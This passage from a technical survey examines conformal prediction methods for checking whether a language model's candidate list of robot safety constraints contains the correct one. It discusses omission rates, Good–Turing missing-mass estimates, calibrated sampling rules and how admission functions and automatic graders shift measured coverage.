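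Hu and colleagues tested eight open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters on three question sets and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With five samples per question, Llama 3.1 8B omitted every correct answer for 4.86% of the TriviaQA questions, and the average bound was 4.91%. With 20 samples, the figures were 2.35% and 2.39%.

These rates depend heavily on the admission function, the rule that decides whether a candidate is correct. The 4.86% comes from a rule that accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference is above 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, the omission rate for five samples was 1.07%, and with 0.7 it was 13.49%. A stricter check, which uses another model to judge whether the two answers imply each other, gave 17.79%. A 90% coverage target would therefore be easy to reach with the loosest rule but impossible with the strictest.

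The team also compared *MiRD* with ConU, an earlier method that drops calibration questions with omissions. *MiRD* removed correct answers less often and kept larger prediction sets, as its higher threshold implies. On TriviaQA, with one of the models, the difference in set size was greater on hard questions, where the model's top answer was wrong, and ConU's sets varied less with difficulty. Larger sets on hard questions are useful for a robot that asks a person for help when the set is large, because it will tend to ask when the model is likely to be wrong.

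### Coverage only when the answer is listed

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) includes the upper limit on coverage in its guarantee. A question is "matchable" if at least one sampled answer matches the reference, so the omission rate is the share of unmatchable questions.

The system, CAELUM, prompts a model to rephrase or clarify each question in five ways, then samples ten answers to each version. It groups the 50 answers by meaning and orders the groups from largest to smallest. The nonconformity score is the share of answers in the groups ahead of the correct one. The score is 0 if the correct answer is in the largest group, and 0.85 if two groups with 60% and 25% of the answers come before it. CAELUM divides the score by a weight that is larger when the answers differ, which loosens the threshold for uncertain questions.

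The first guarantee comes from calibrating only on matchable questions:

P(kept | listed) ≥ 1 − α.

This is the dropping method again, but with an accurate description of what it achieves. It makes no promise about total coverage.

In the main experiments, Azizi tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on six question sets, calibrating on all the questions with a coverage target of 90%. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equaled the share of matchable questions, the highest possible value. Only two combinations reached 90%. For Qwen3-8B, coverage was 81.1% on TriviaQA, 53.3% on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and 36.7% on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The weights barely changed the size of the prediction sets, because most sets already contained every group of answers.

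A larger model helped only a little. In a separate comparison, moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B raised the share of matchable questions from 61.1% to 66.0%, and from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA. The strongest current models have far more factual knowledge than either, so these rates are a poor guide to how they would perform, but the ceiling applies to any model.

Azizi's second guarantee concerns questions that look matchable in advance. A simple classifier sees only the question and predicts whether the model will produce the right answer. Let ρ be the share of mistakes among the questions it accepts, meaning those that turn out not to be matchable. If the engineers calibrate on accepted questions only, then

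1 − α − ρ ≤ P(kept | accepted) ≤ 1 − ρ.

With α = 10% and ρ = 3%, coverage among accepted questions is between 87% and 97%. A robot could use such a classifier to decide, before asking for any constraints, whether the model's list is likely to be complete for the scene. If not, it would ask a person from the start.

The classifier needs to be good, and this one was mediocre. Coverage averaged 74% among accepted questions, compared with 65% overall. Those averages exclude runs where the classifier did badly on the calibration labels, so they make it look somewhat better than it was. In a separate audit without this exclusion, the classifier accepted 58% of questions at its normal setting, and 26.5% of these were not matchable. At a stricter setting it accepted only 19%, and 16.1% of these were still not matchable, so coverage among them could not exceed about 84%.

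Omissions are easier to predict after the model has answered. A second classifier, which also uses how the 50 answers cluster, ranked a question with an omission above one without it 78% of the time. Azizi used it to decide when to add a label meaning that the answer is absent, much like KnowNo's "not listed" option. Coverage was 92.4% when correct uses of that label counted as successes, and 65.2% when only actual answers counted. The system added the label to 46% of questions, correctly in 57% of those cases. A robot with these figures would often stop to ask for a constraint it already had.

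Different models also tended to fail on the same questions. Any two of the three main models agreed about 81% of the time on whether a question was matchable, compared with the 50% to 53% expected if their failures were independent. If vision-language models also tend to fail on the same constraints, asking a second one to extend the list will recover fewer missing constraints than it would if their failures were independent.

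### What a robot builder could claim

All four methods, and the infinite scores of Wang, Kuang and colleagues, have been tested only on question answering, without robots, camera images or safety constraints. But the proofs do not depend on the subject matter, so engineers could apply the methods to lists of candidate constraints if they can label whether each list contains a correct one.

Suppose they have 200 labelled scenes with 16 omissions. The methods would support these claims:

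| Method | Settings | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, with the corrected condition | 10% total error | The estimated minimum error is 8.5%, so the 90% target appears achievable |
| Wang, Fan and Wang | 10% omission limit | None, because the method abstains |
| Wang, Fan and Wang | 12% omission limit, 5% selection limit | Total error is at most 16.4%, with 95% confidence in the omission part |
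| Hu and colleagues | 5% selection limit | Total error is at most about 13%, on average over calibration sets |
| Azizi | 10% error when listed | The set contains the correct constraint in 90% of scenes where the list does |

The method in the first row gives the most useful threshold, and I expect most builders to prefer a single number for total error. But the threshold should come with a confidence bound on the omission rate, since a finite threshold alone doesn't establish that the target is achievable. The claim in the last row is the easiest to misread, because the condition in "90% coverage when the constraint is listed" sounds minor. With an omission rate of 35%, that claim would mean 58.5% coverage overall.

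All of these methods count a prediction set as correct if it contains one correct answer. As with KnowNo, this is not enough when a scene requires several constraints. Engineers would have to count a list as an omission if it lacks any required constraint. Li and colleagues' rule would still work with this definition, because enlarging a prediction set cannot increase the number of missing constraints. However, the definition would raise the omission rate and so lower the ceiling on coverage.

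### Why the omission rate may change in a new building

The omission rate is an average over a particular mix of scenes, measured with a particular camera and prompt. Suppose engineers calibrate in a home where 90% of scenes contain only ordinary objects and 10% contain something unusual, such as laboratory glassware. The model omits the correct constraint in 5% of the ordinary scenes and 35% of the unusual ones, or 8% overall. If they then move the robot to a building where 40% of scenes contain something unusual, the omission rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 35% = 17%, although the model is no worse at either type of scene. Coverage can no longer exceed 83%. If the old threshold still keeps the correct constraint in 97.8% of the scenes where the model lists it, coverage will be about 81%.

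If the engineers know the new mix and the omission rate for each type of scene, they can predict this change. Changes within a type are harder to predict. A camera at a different height may hide objects that were visible before, and the new building may have hazards that the constraint format cannot express. Omission rates can differ greatly even with the same model and the same number of samples. In Azizi's results, the rate was 19% on TriviaQA and 63% on SimpleQA.

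A better nonconformity score cannot recover a correct constraint that the model never proposed. Wang, Kuang and colleagues calibrated on multiple-choice questions from one academic subject and tested on another. Their score, which uses a model's internal activations as well as how often it gives each answer, reduced the average error from 14.4% to 11.9% compared with an earlier method. Both methods chose from the same sampled answers, so the improvement came entirely from keeping more of the correct answers among them. The researchers do not claim that their score restores the coverage guarantee when the subject changes.

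The robot is also unlikely to detect the change by itself, so someone has to label scenes in the new building to measure the omission rate there. If they label 29 scenes and find no omissions, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. But if the true rate is 8%, they have only a 9% chance of finding no omissions in 29 scenes, so they would usually need to label many more.

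## Sampling more candidates and estimating what is still unseen

Drawing more candidates lowers the omission rate, but each extra draw helps less. In one test by Hu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave no correct answer for 13.5% of TriviaQA questions with five samples, 10.1% with ten, 8.6% with 15 and 7.6% with 20. A robot that always draws 20 candidates wastes time in scenes where the first one is right, and may still miss the right one in harder scenes.

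If every draw were independent and correct with the same probability p, the number of draws would be easy to choose. All t draws miss with probability (1 − p)ᵗ, so the smallest number that brings this down to α is

t = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − p)⌉.

For p = 0.3, it takes seven draws to bring the omission rate below α = 10%. But p is unknown and varies between scenes. If p is 0.6 in half of the scenes and 0 in the other half, its average is still 0.3, but no number of draws can bring the omission rate below 50%.

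Researchers have tried calibrating a rule for when to stop sampling, predicting the number of samples in advance, and estimating how likely the next sample is to be new. They tested these methods on text, code and chest X-rays, not on robots.

### A calibrated stopping rule

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the candidate list one draw at a time.

1. Draw a candidate from the model.
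2. Discard it if its quality score is below a threshold λ₂. In the experiments, this score is the probability the model gives to the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if it overlaps with a candidate already on the list by more than λ₁.
4. Otherwise, add it to the list. Stop if a confidence score for the whole list, such as the quality of its best candidate, has reached λ₃.
5. Stop after 20 draws in any case.

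The overlap check compares wording, so it might discard a constraint as a duplicate of one with a different meaning. For example, "Do not carry the cup above the laptop" and "do not carry the cup around the laptop" differ by only one word.

Calibration tests many combinations of the three thresholds on labelled examples. For each combination, it counts the examples whose final list has no correct candidate and computes how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were α. A combination is valid if this probability is small enough after a correction for testing many combinations. Calibration then selects the valid combination with the best balance of short lists and few wasted draws. The selected thresholds have true coverage of at least 1 − α with a confidence chosen in advance, such as 95%. The proof requires independent examples from one distribution.

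With 200 scenes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, even a combination tested alone passes only if it fails in at most 12 scenes. Suppose 16 of the 200 lists still lack the correct constraint after all 20 draws, as in the earlier example. Every combination then fails in at least 16 scenes, so none passes, and the method produces no list for any scene, including the easy ones.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. The average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of draws.

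The X-ray task is the most similar to a robot's, since the model starts from an image and can leave out something important. A report counted as correct only if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. For a robot, each draw could likewise be a complete set of constraints that counts as correct only if nothing is missing.

### Predicting how many draws a scene needs

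*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents Generative Prediction Sets, a method that calibrates the number of draws directly.

For each calibration prompt, they record K, the number of draws up to and including the first correct answer. They allow at most 25 draws and set K to 26 if all of them are wrong. A separate predictor estimates f̂(x), the probability that a single draw will be correct, from the prompt alone. Putting f̂(x) into the formula for t gives a first guess, q̂(x). The nonconformity score is the shortfall, max(0, K − q̂(x)), and the usual conformal threshold on these scores is the number of extra draws added to every guess.

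Suppose calibration adds four draws at a 90% target. In a scene where the predictor estimates a 30% chance of success per draw, the first guess is seven, so the robot draws 11 candidates. If the estimate is 10%, the guess is 22 and the total is 26. This exceeds the limit of 25, so the method abstains and the robot needs a fallback. The guarantee counts abstentions as successes:

P(the list contains a correct answer, or the method abstains) ≥ 1 − α.

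Generative Prediction Sets can abstain in some scenes and not others, which is its advantage over Conformal Language Modeling. Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o mini. The model produced a correct answer within 25 draws for about 85% of the problems. Conformal Language Modeling gave no answers until the permitted error reached 20%, and did not stop abstaining entirely until 25%. At a permitted error of about 10%, Generative Prediction Sets with the better of its two predictors gave a list containing a correct answer for at least 45% of the questions on MATH and on two other datasets. It did less well on a set of programming tasks, probably because the predictor had only 150 training examples.

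A robot could use this method to request all its candidates in one batch, or to ask a person for help before drawing any. Engineers could also adapt it to scenes with several constraints by defining K as the draw on which the last required constraint appears. The guarantee would still hold, since it requires only a value of K for each scene. But the returned list contains every distinct draw, so a cautious filter would also enforce many wrong constraints.

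### Missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate

After some number of draws, the missing mass is the total probability of all the answers that have not yet appeared. Let p(y|x) be the probability that one draw in scene x gives the answer y. All t draws miss y with probability (1 − p(y|x))ᵗ, so the expected missing mass is

θ(x, t) = Σ_y p(y|x) (1 − p(y|x))ᵗ.

It falls with each draw, by less each time. Nobody knows the individual probabilities, but the draws themselves provide an estimate. If N₁ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

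θ̂ = N₁ / t.

I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimator in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the idea came largely from Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

One justification is that an answer with probability p appears exactly once in t draws with probability t·p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹. Summing this over all answers and dividing by t gives Σ p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, the expected missing mass after t − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, points out that the estimate is therefore one draw behind. After a single draw, it always equals 1.

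Suppose the robot asks the model 20 times for the most important constraint on carrying the cup, and a second model merges replies with the same meaning:

| Constraint | Replies |
|---|---|
| Do not set the cup down on the keyboard | 9 |
| Keep the cup ten centimetres from the screen | 6 |
| Move slowly beside the laptop | 2 |
| Keep the cup upright | 1 |
| Do not catch the power cable | 1 |
| Do not knock the phone off the counter | 1 |

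Three constraints appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next reply would name a new constraint (the missing mass) is 3/20 = 0.15.

This estimate is rough. If the merging step had mistaken two of the nine keyboard replies for two separate new candidates, N₁ would be five and the estimate 0.25. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from t draws is within 1/t + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/t) of the true missing mass. For 20 draws and 95% confidence, this comes to 1.18, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 2,600 draws. The bound holds for every possible distribution, so typical errors are much smaller.

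The draws must also be independent. If the model writes several different candidates in one reply, as in KnowNo, each appears once and the estimate is 1 no matter how complete the list is. Dependence can also make the estimate too low. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a sequence that repeats each symbol two or more times before moving on to another, usually a new one. Hardly any symbol appears exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero. But if each symbol appears two or three times in a row with equal probability, the next symbol is new about 40% of the time.

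### When another draw is worth making

Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), introduced in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), uses missing mass both to decide when to stop drawing samples and to build the prediction set.

For the first decision, they need to know how much one more draw would reduce the missing mass. From the formula for θ, the expected reduction is

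θ(x, t) − θ(x, t + 1) = Σ_y p(y|x)² (1 − p(y|x))ᵗ.

The same sum appears in the expected number of answers that come up exactly twice in t + 2 draws, which is the sum multiplied by (t + 2)(t + 1)/2. If N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared twice so far, the reduction is therefore approximately

2N₂ / t².

In the example, only "move slowly beside the laptop" has appeared twice, so one more draw should lower the missing mass by an estimated 2/400 = 0.005, from 0.15 to about 0.145. In simulations with 100 possible answers, this estimate of the drop was much less noisy than the difference between successive Good–Turing estimates.

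Noorani and colleagues prove that, for a fixed average number of draws, the average missing mass is lowest when the last draw in every scene reduces that scene's missing mass by the same amount. The robot should therefore keep drawing in each scene until the estimated reduction falls to a threshold shared by all scenes. Engineers choose this threshold using one part of the calibration data, so that the average number of draws stays within their limit.

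Suppose the threshold is 0.004. After 20 replies the estimate is 0.005, so the robot draws again. If the next three replies all repeat the keyboard constraint, the estimate drops to 2/23² ≈ 0.0038 and the robot stops. If the 21st reply is instead "keep the cup upright", two constraints have now appeared twice, so the estimate rises to 4/21² ≈ 0.009 and the robot continues. A practical version also needs a minimum number of draws, because the estimate is zero until some constraint has appeared twice.

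### When the set must include "everything else"

CPQ then adds a label called "everything else", which stands for all the answers that have not appeared. It plays the same role as KnowNo's "not listed" option, but its probability comes from counting draws, not from asking the model. The nonconformity scores are

- 1 − p̂(y|x) for an answer y that has appeared, and
- 2 − θ̂ for "everything else".

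A set that includes "everything else" rules out very little, so Noorani and colleagues penalize including that label far more heavily than including one more candidate. Every candidate that has appeared scores below 1 and "everything else" scores at least 1, so it enters the set only after all of them. Scenes with a high missing mass get the label before scenes with a low one.

Good–Turing estimation also has a formula for p̂(y|x). An answer that has appeared r times gets the probability (r + 1)N_{r+1}/(t·N_r), where N_r is the number of answers that have appeared r times. In the example, this would give the keyboard constraint a probability of zero, because no constraint has appeared ten times. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the method does worse than plain frequencies for common items. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues instead scale the plain frequencies so that they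 and the missing mass add up to 1. The keyboard constraint then has a probability of 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38 and a score of 0.62, while "everything else" scores 1.85.

Calibration works in the usual way. If the correct answer for a calibration scene never appeared, the scene gets the score of "everything else", so every scene has a finite score. If the calibration scenes and the new scene are exchangeable, the coverage theorem states that

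P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where a set with "everything else" counts as containing any answer that has not appeared. The proof is the same ranking argument as before. It stays valid because the engineers choose the drawing threshold on separate data, so every scene goes through the same procedure.

The two cases from the previous section both have 200 calibration scenes and a 90% target, so the threshold is the score at rank 181. If 16 scenes have omissions, the other 184 have scores below 1, so the threshold is also below 1. No prediction set then includes "everything else", and all the omissions fall within the permitted error.

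If 24 scenes have omissions, only 176 scores are below 1. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest score among those 24, which comes from the scene with the fifth-highest estimated missing mass. If that estimate is 0.40, the robot keeps every candidate in every scene and adds "everything else" wherever the estimated missing mass is at least 0.40. The estimate for the scene with the cup is only 0.15, so the robot does not add the label there.

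### Results on three datasets

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on naming a shape from the code that draws it, solving arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, and working out dates. They used Llama 3 8B for the shapes and dates and Mixtral 8x7B for the arithmetic. An answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

They compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a later variant that filters the samples in sequence. Neither has an "everything else" label, so they added one to each. All three methods had the same average number of draws. The table shows how often the prediction set included "everything else".

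| Task | Target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ's coverage was within about one percentage point of the target on each task. The 16% figure for arithmetic is uncertain because its standard deviation across random splits of the data was 14 percentage points.

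The targets for shapes and dates are also lower than a robot would need. In further tests with a 90% target, CPQ's sets included the "everything else" label 76% of the time for shapes, compared with 77% for Conformal Language Modeling. For dates, the figures were 72% and 63%, but Conformal Language Modeling reached only 84% coverage. On the arithmetic problems, CPQ never needed the label at a 90% target but needed it in 48% of cases at 97%. This jump fits the calibration example, because the label becomes necessary only when the permitted error is smaller than the omission rate.

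### What the model might still say, and what is true

The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the model's next proposal will be new, but the robot needs the probability that the correct constraint is missing. These probabilities are equal only if the model proposes each constraint as often as that constraint is correct. Noorani and colleagues assume this to prove that their drawing rule and scores are optimal, but not to prove coverage.

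Let P(Y = y | x) be the true probability that y is the correct constraint in scene x. After t draws, the expected probability of an omission is

Σ_y P(Y = y | x) (1 − p(y|x))ᵗ.

The omission probability equals the missing mass if P(Y = y | x) and p(y|x) are the same. But if the correct constraint is certainly "do not carry the cup above the laptop" and the model never proposes it, then p(y|x) is 0 for that constraint and the omission probability is 1 after any number of draws.

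The estimate does not reveal this. If the model proposes the keyboard constraint 14 times and the screen constraint six times, no constraint has appeared exactly once or twice, so the estimated missing mass and the estimated benefit of another draw are both zero. The robot therefore stops sampling with a list that appears complete, and carries the water over the laptop.

If the model proposes the correct constraint rarely rather than never, more draws help, but slowly. A constraint that appears in 2% of replies has a 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% chance of still being missing after 20 draws, and a 13% chance after 100. If it appears in only 0.1% of replies, it has a 37% chance of still being missing after 1,000 draws.

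The estimate can also be too pessimistic. If nine of 20 replies name the correct constraint and the other 11 each name a different trivial one, the estimated missing mass is 0.55, even though the list contains the constraint the robot needs.

This objection does not apply when the goal is to measure what the model itself could still output. For example, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed Good–Turing estimator to gauge how much knowledge a language model has but has not yet expressed, such as the names of theorems.

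Azizi tested how well the Good–Turing estimate detects real omissions, using 50 answers per question and 29 combinations of model and question set. The estimate ranked a question with an omission above one without an omission only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. A threshold that caught 90% of the omissions also flagged every question without one. The answers came from five differently worded prompts at a low sampling temperature, which makes models repeat themselves, so the estimate might do better with more varied answers. Still, the result is strong evidence against using the estimate alone as a warning signal.

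### The cost of restoring validity

CPQ's coverage theorem still holds despite the objection because the calibration set contains true labels. If the model often repeats itself while missing the correct constraint, this also happens in some calibration scenes, which raises the threshold. The less reliably the missing mass detects omissions, the more often the robot must add "everything else".

When no answer has appeared exactly once, the missing mass estimate is zero and "everything else" gets the maximum score of 2. If 20 of 200 calibration scenes are omissions of this kind, they fill ranks 181 to 200. At a 90% target, the threshold is then 2, so in this extreme case every prediction set includes "everything else", even where the model is right.

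This probably explains Azizi's results from testing CPQ's calibration step with a 90% target. The step added "everything else" to about 85% of sets on average, and to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. When it added that label, the correct answer was missing only 38% of the time. Azizi fixed the number of draws at 50 instead of using CPQ's drawing rule, which might have reduced the omissions. But that rule relies on the same assumption, and it stops early when a model keeps repeating the same few wrong answers.

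The restored guarantee also holds only on average. "Everything else" enters the prediction set last in scenes where the model repeats itself most, so the omissions that calibration leaves uncovered occur where the list looks most complete and neither the robot nor a person watching it has a reason to stop.

A better score would reduce how often the extra label is needed without changing the theorem. Azizi's trained detector, which uses 15 features of the question and the answers, needed that label about half as often as CPQ's calibration step. Hu and colleagues and Li and colleagues instead measure omissions directly from labels. This gives a valid average for a fixed number of draws, but the robot can't use it to tell which scene has the omission.

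### Getting the model to propose more

Sampling the same prompt repeatedly cannot produce a constraint that the model never gives in response to it. To find such a constraint, the robot has to change the question, the model, or the information it provides.

**Varied prompts.** A model might never mention carrying water over the laptop when asked for the most important constraint, but mention it half the time when asked what a spill could damage. Four independent draws with the second question would then find the constraint with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%. The best evidence that varying the prompt works for robots comes from Brunke and colleagues, who found far more of the true constraints by asking separately about each pair of objects than by using a single prompt.

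Azizi found that sampling more answers brought diminishing gains, even with varied prompts. Going from one answer to ten for each of five prompts increased the share of questions with a correct answer on the list by 3 to 14 percentage points in the combinations that had room to improve. The second answer per prompt added 2.2 points on average, but the tenth added only 0.3. Azizi did not compare the five prompts with a single prompt sampled the same total number of times, so the experiment does not show how much the rewording helped.

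When candidates come from several prompts, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance that another sample from the same mix of prompts will yield something new. It doesn't estimate what an additional prompt might reveal.

In a pilot experiment, Azizi paired each of four models with Phi-4 and combined their lists of answers. The correct answer was missing from 37% of the four models' lists on average, from 29% of Phi-4's, and from 23% of the combined lists. Adding a second model therefore helped, but far less than it would have if the models had failed independently, which would have brought the figure down to about 11%.

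Merging two lists is safer than replacing one with the other. When Azizi simulated replacing the original model's set with Phi-4's, about 14% of questions gained a correct answer but about 6% lost one. In another experiment, on PopQA, Azizi used Qwen3-32B as the second model when a detector judged that the answer was probably missing. This added a correct answer for at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have needed the "answer absent" label. These are small open-weight models answering factual questions, and stronger vision-language models might complement each other better on household hazards.

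**Retrieved examples.** A robot could also look up similar labelled scenes and add their constraints to the list. A past scene with a glass of juice and a tablet could supply the constraint about water and laptops even if the model would never propose it. Azizi suggests retrieval as a possible way to address missing answers but does not test it.

The Good–Turing estimate is more useful here because engineers can apply it to true labels instead of the model's replies. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) does this to test whether a new example has a label that never occurred in the calibration data. Suppose 12 constraints are each correct in exactly one of 200 labelled scenes. Then about 12/200 = 6% of new scenes will need a constraint that appears in none of the 200. Retrieval can't supply those constraints, so the model would have to propose them.

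Engineers must keep the scenes used for retrieval separate from those used for calibration. Otherwise, a calibration scene could retrieve its own label, and its candidate list would seem complete even though a new scene's list would not be. They must also recalibrate after adding a prompt, a model or a retrieval step.

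## Deciding whether a proposed constraint is correct

Before engineers can count omissions, they need a rule for which candidates are correct. This rule, called an admission function, takes the scene, the reference answer and a candidate, and returns 1 if the candidate counts as correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a labeller's reference answer for a calibration scene is "do not carry the cup above the laptop", and the model proposes "keep the water from passing over the computer". If the rule required identical words, the scene would count as an omission, although the robot has the constraint it needs.

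Engineers use this function during calibration and testing, so the measured omission rate, the threshold and the coverage all depend on it. The robot never uses it during deployment, because a new scene has no reference answer.

### Admissible answers in conformal prediction

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*, gave the first full treatment of the problem. They assume that each input x has a set f(x) of acceptable answers, which usually nobody can write out in full. The dataset supplies one of them, y, and the admission function g uses it to find others:

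A(x, y) = {y′ : g(x, y, y′) = 1}.

The theorem requires A(x, y) to include y and lie within f(x), so g may miss acceptable answers but must never admit a wrong one.

During calibration, each example gets the lowest nonconformity score of any answer in A(x, y). If the model gives the reference wording a probability of 0.15 and the wording about water and the computer 0.55, the scene's score falls from 0.85 to 0.45. The threshold is still the score at the usual rank, and the guarantee becomes

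P(C(X) contains at least one admissible answer) ≥ 1 − α.

Lower scores give a stricter threshold and smaller prediction sets. When Fisch and colleagues answered questions using Wikipedia with a 90% coverage target, the average set shrank from 1,246 short stretches of text to 198. The larger sets had contained an acceptable answer 98% of the time, which was more than the target required.

However, the team considered only 5,000 candidates per question and discarded the 20% of test questions whose answer was not among them, so the test did not account for omissions. Covering 90% of the remaining questions amounts to covering about 72% of all the questions.

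### Rules that are too strict or too loose

Exact match is the simplest admission function. It works when the model picks from fixed terms such as "above" and "around". With free text, however, it can mark a constraint as missing when the model proposed it in different words, as in the example of the water and the computer.

Counting shared words is no better. The incorrect constraint "Do not carry the cup behind the laptop" shares six words with the reference, out of eight distinct words across the two sentences. The correct wording about water and the computer shares only "the".

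Azizi used a looser rule, designed for short factual answers, that accepts a candidate if it passes any of several tests. One test, ROUGE-L, takes the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, doubles its length and divides by their total number of words. A candidate passes this test if the result exceeds 0.15. The wording about water and the computer scores 4/16 = 0.25 and passes, but only because both sentences contain "the" twice. "Move slowly beside the laptop" scores 4/13 ≈ 0.31 and also passes, so a list with only that constraint would wrongly count as containing the correct answer.

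Another of Azizi's tests compares sentences as vectors, and the result depends heavily on the encoder that produces them. Azizi tried four encoders on the same generated answers to PopQA questions. The share of questions with a matching answer was 53.6% with the usual encoder, 76.2% with a larger one and 100% with another. That last encoder merged the answers to each question into one group and matched that group to the reference, so the result looked perfect, with 100% coverage and one answer per set.

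Mutual entailment, the strictest rule that Hu and colleagues tried, accepts a candidate only if an entailment model classifies each sentence as following from the other. With 20 samples per question, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to the 70-billion-parameter version only partly made up for this strictness, reducing the omission rate from 10.7% to 4.5%.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that entailment and admissibility criteria may accept incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the link between the guarantee and correctness.

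### How often automatic judges are wrong

Engineers can also ask a language model whether a candidate means the same as the reference. These judges are very accurate when answers are short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 graded whole-number answers to mathematics problems. Compared with exact rules, it was too lenient in 0.50% of cases and too strict in 0.19%. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a DeepSeek judge agreed with a person on 120 of 124 answers to difficult exam questions.

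Legal answers are closer to constraints because both can be partly right. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted about 3% of those they considered wrong.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares several graders on 384 general-knowledge answers that people had labelled correct or incorrect. The last column below applies the graders' error rates to a robot's candidate lists.

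| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Measured omission rate if the true rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Answer contains the reference | 28.4% | 5.8% | 27% |
| BEM, a model trained to recognise equivalent answers | 15.3% | 39.5% | 3% |
| Language model giving a yes-or-no verdict | 19.8% | 2.7% | 23% |
| FactForm, the team's own grader | 8.2% | 7.3% | 11% |

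If a grader rejects a share a of correct candidates and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the measured rate is

0.08(1 − b)⁵ + 0.92a(1 − b)⁴.

The calculation assumes five different candidates per list, exactly one correct candidate in 92% of scenes, and independent errors. It treats the partial scores that some graders give as probabilities of acceptance. Error rates for constraints may also differ from those for general knowledge. Even so, the same lists could appear to have an omission rate of 3% or 80%, depending on the grader.

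Longer lists make lenient errors more harmful. If all 20 candidates on a list are wrong, the yes-or-no judge would accept at least one about 42% of the time.

FactForm has a language model fill in a fixed form. When the answer doesn't match the reference, the model consults facts retrieved using only the question. This helps when the reference answers are incomplete. The team estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in the dataset were factually correct. A robot's calibration set could have the same problem if labellers write down only one of several acceptable constraints.

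An admission function g that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient. Rejecting a correct candidate leads to larger prediction sets or makes the target seem out of reach, but coverage remains valid, whereas accepting an incorrect candidate can invalidate the guarantee. Fisch and colleagues sketch a correction that starts by measuring, on labelled examples, how often the best-scoring answer that g admits is wrong. If this happens at most 3% of the time, calibrating at 93% is enough for 90% true coverage, because the 7% calibration error and the 3% admission error add up to at most 10%.

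A robot's calibration set is usually small enough for people to check by hand. For example, 200 scenes with five candidate constraints each require 1,000 comparisons. Labellers can disagree, so a second one is worthwhile. Feng, Zhang and Chen's two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third person settled those cases.

### Stricter constraints as acceptable substitutes

Under mutual entailment, "keep liquids away from electronics" does not match "do not carry the cup of water above the laptop", because the narrower rule does not entail the broader one. But a robot that obeys the broader rule also obeys the narrower one, so entailment in that direction is enough for safety constraints.

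Let S(c) be the safe set of constraint c, meaning all the motions that c allows. A candidate c can stand in for the reference c* if

S(c) ⊆ S(c*),

so that every motion the candidate allows is also allowed by the reference.

Suppose the reference requires the gripper to stay at least 20 cm from the laptop, and the model proposes 30 cm. Let d(p) be the distance in metres from position p to the laptop. The two constraints correspond to the functions

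h₂₀(p) = d(p) − 0.20 and h₃₀(p) = d(p) − 0.30,

which are zero or positive wherever the gripper may go. To test the candidate, engineers find the smallest value of the reference's function over all the positions that the candidate allows:

min {h₂₀(p) : h₃₀(p) ≥ 0} = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

The result is not negative, so 30 cm is an acceptable substitute. If the reference is 30 cm and the candidate 20 cm, the result is −0.10. The candidate would allow the gripper to pass 25 cm from the laptop, which the reference forbids. A similarity score cannot distinguish a stricter candidate from a looser one, because swapping the reference and the candidate does not change the score. For the same reason, if a template only allows steps of 5 cm, engineers should round a clearance of 22 cm up to 25 cm.

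Inclusion can depend on the scene. "Keep the cup over the left half of the counter" implies "do not carry the cup above the laptop" only if the laptop is entirely on the right. An entailment model that reads only the two sentences doesn't have the laptop's position, but software with a 3D map can check it. The comparison must also cover everything the reference restricts. "Stay 30 cm away" does not imply "stay 20 cm away and move slowly", because it allows fast motion.

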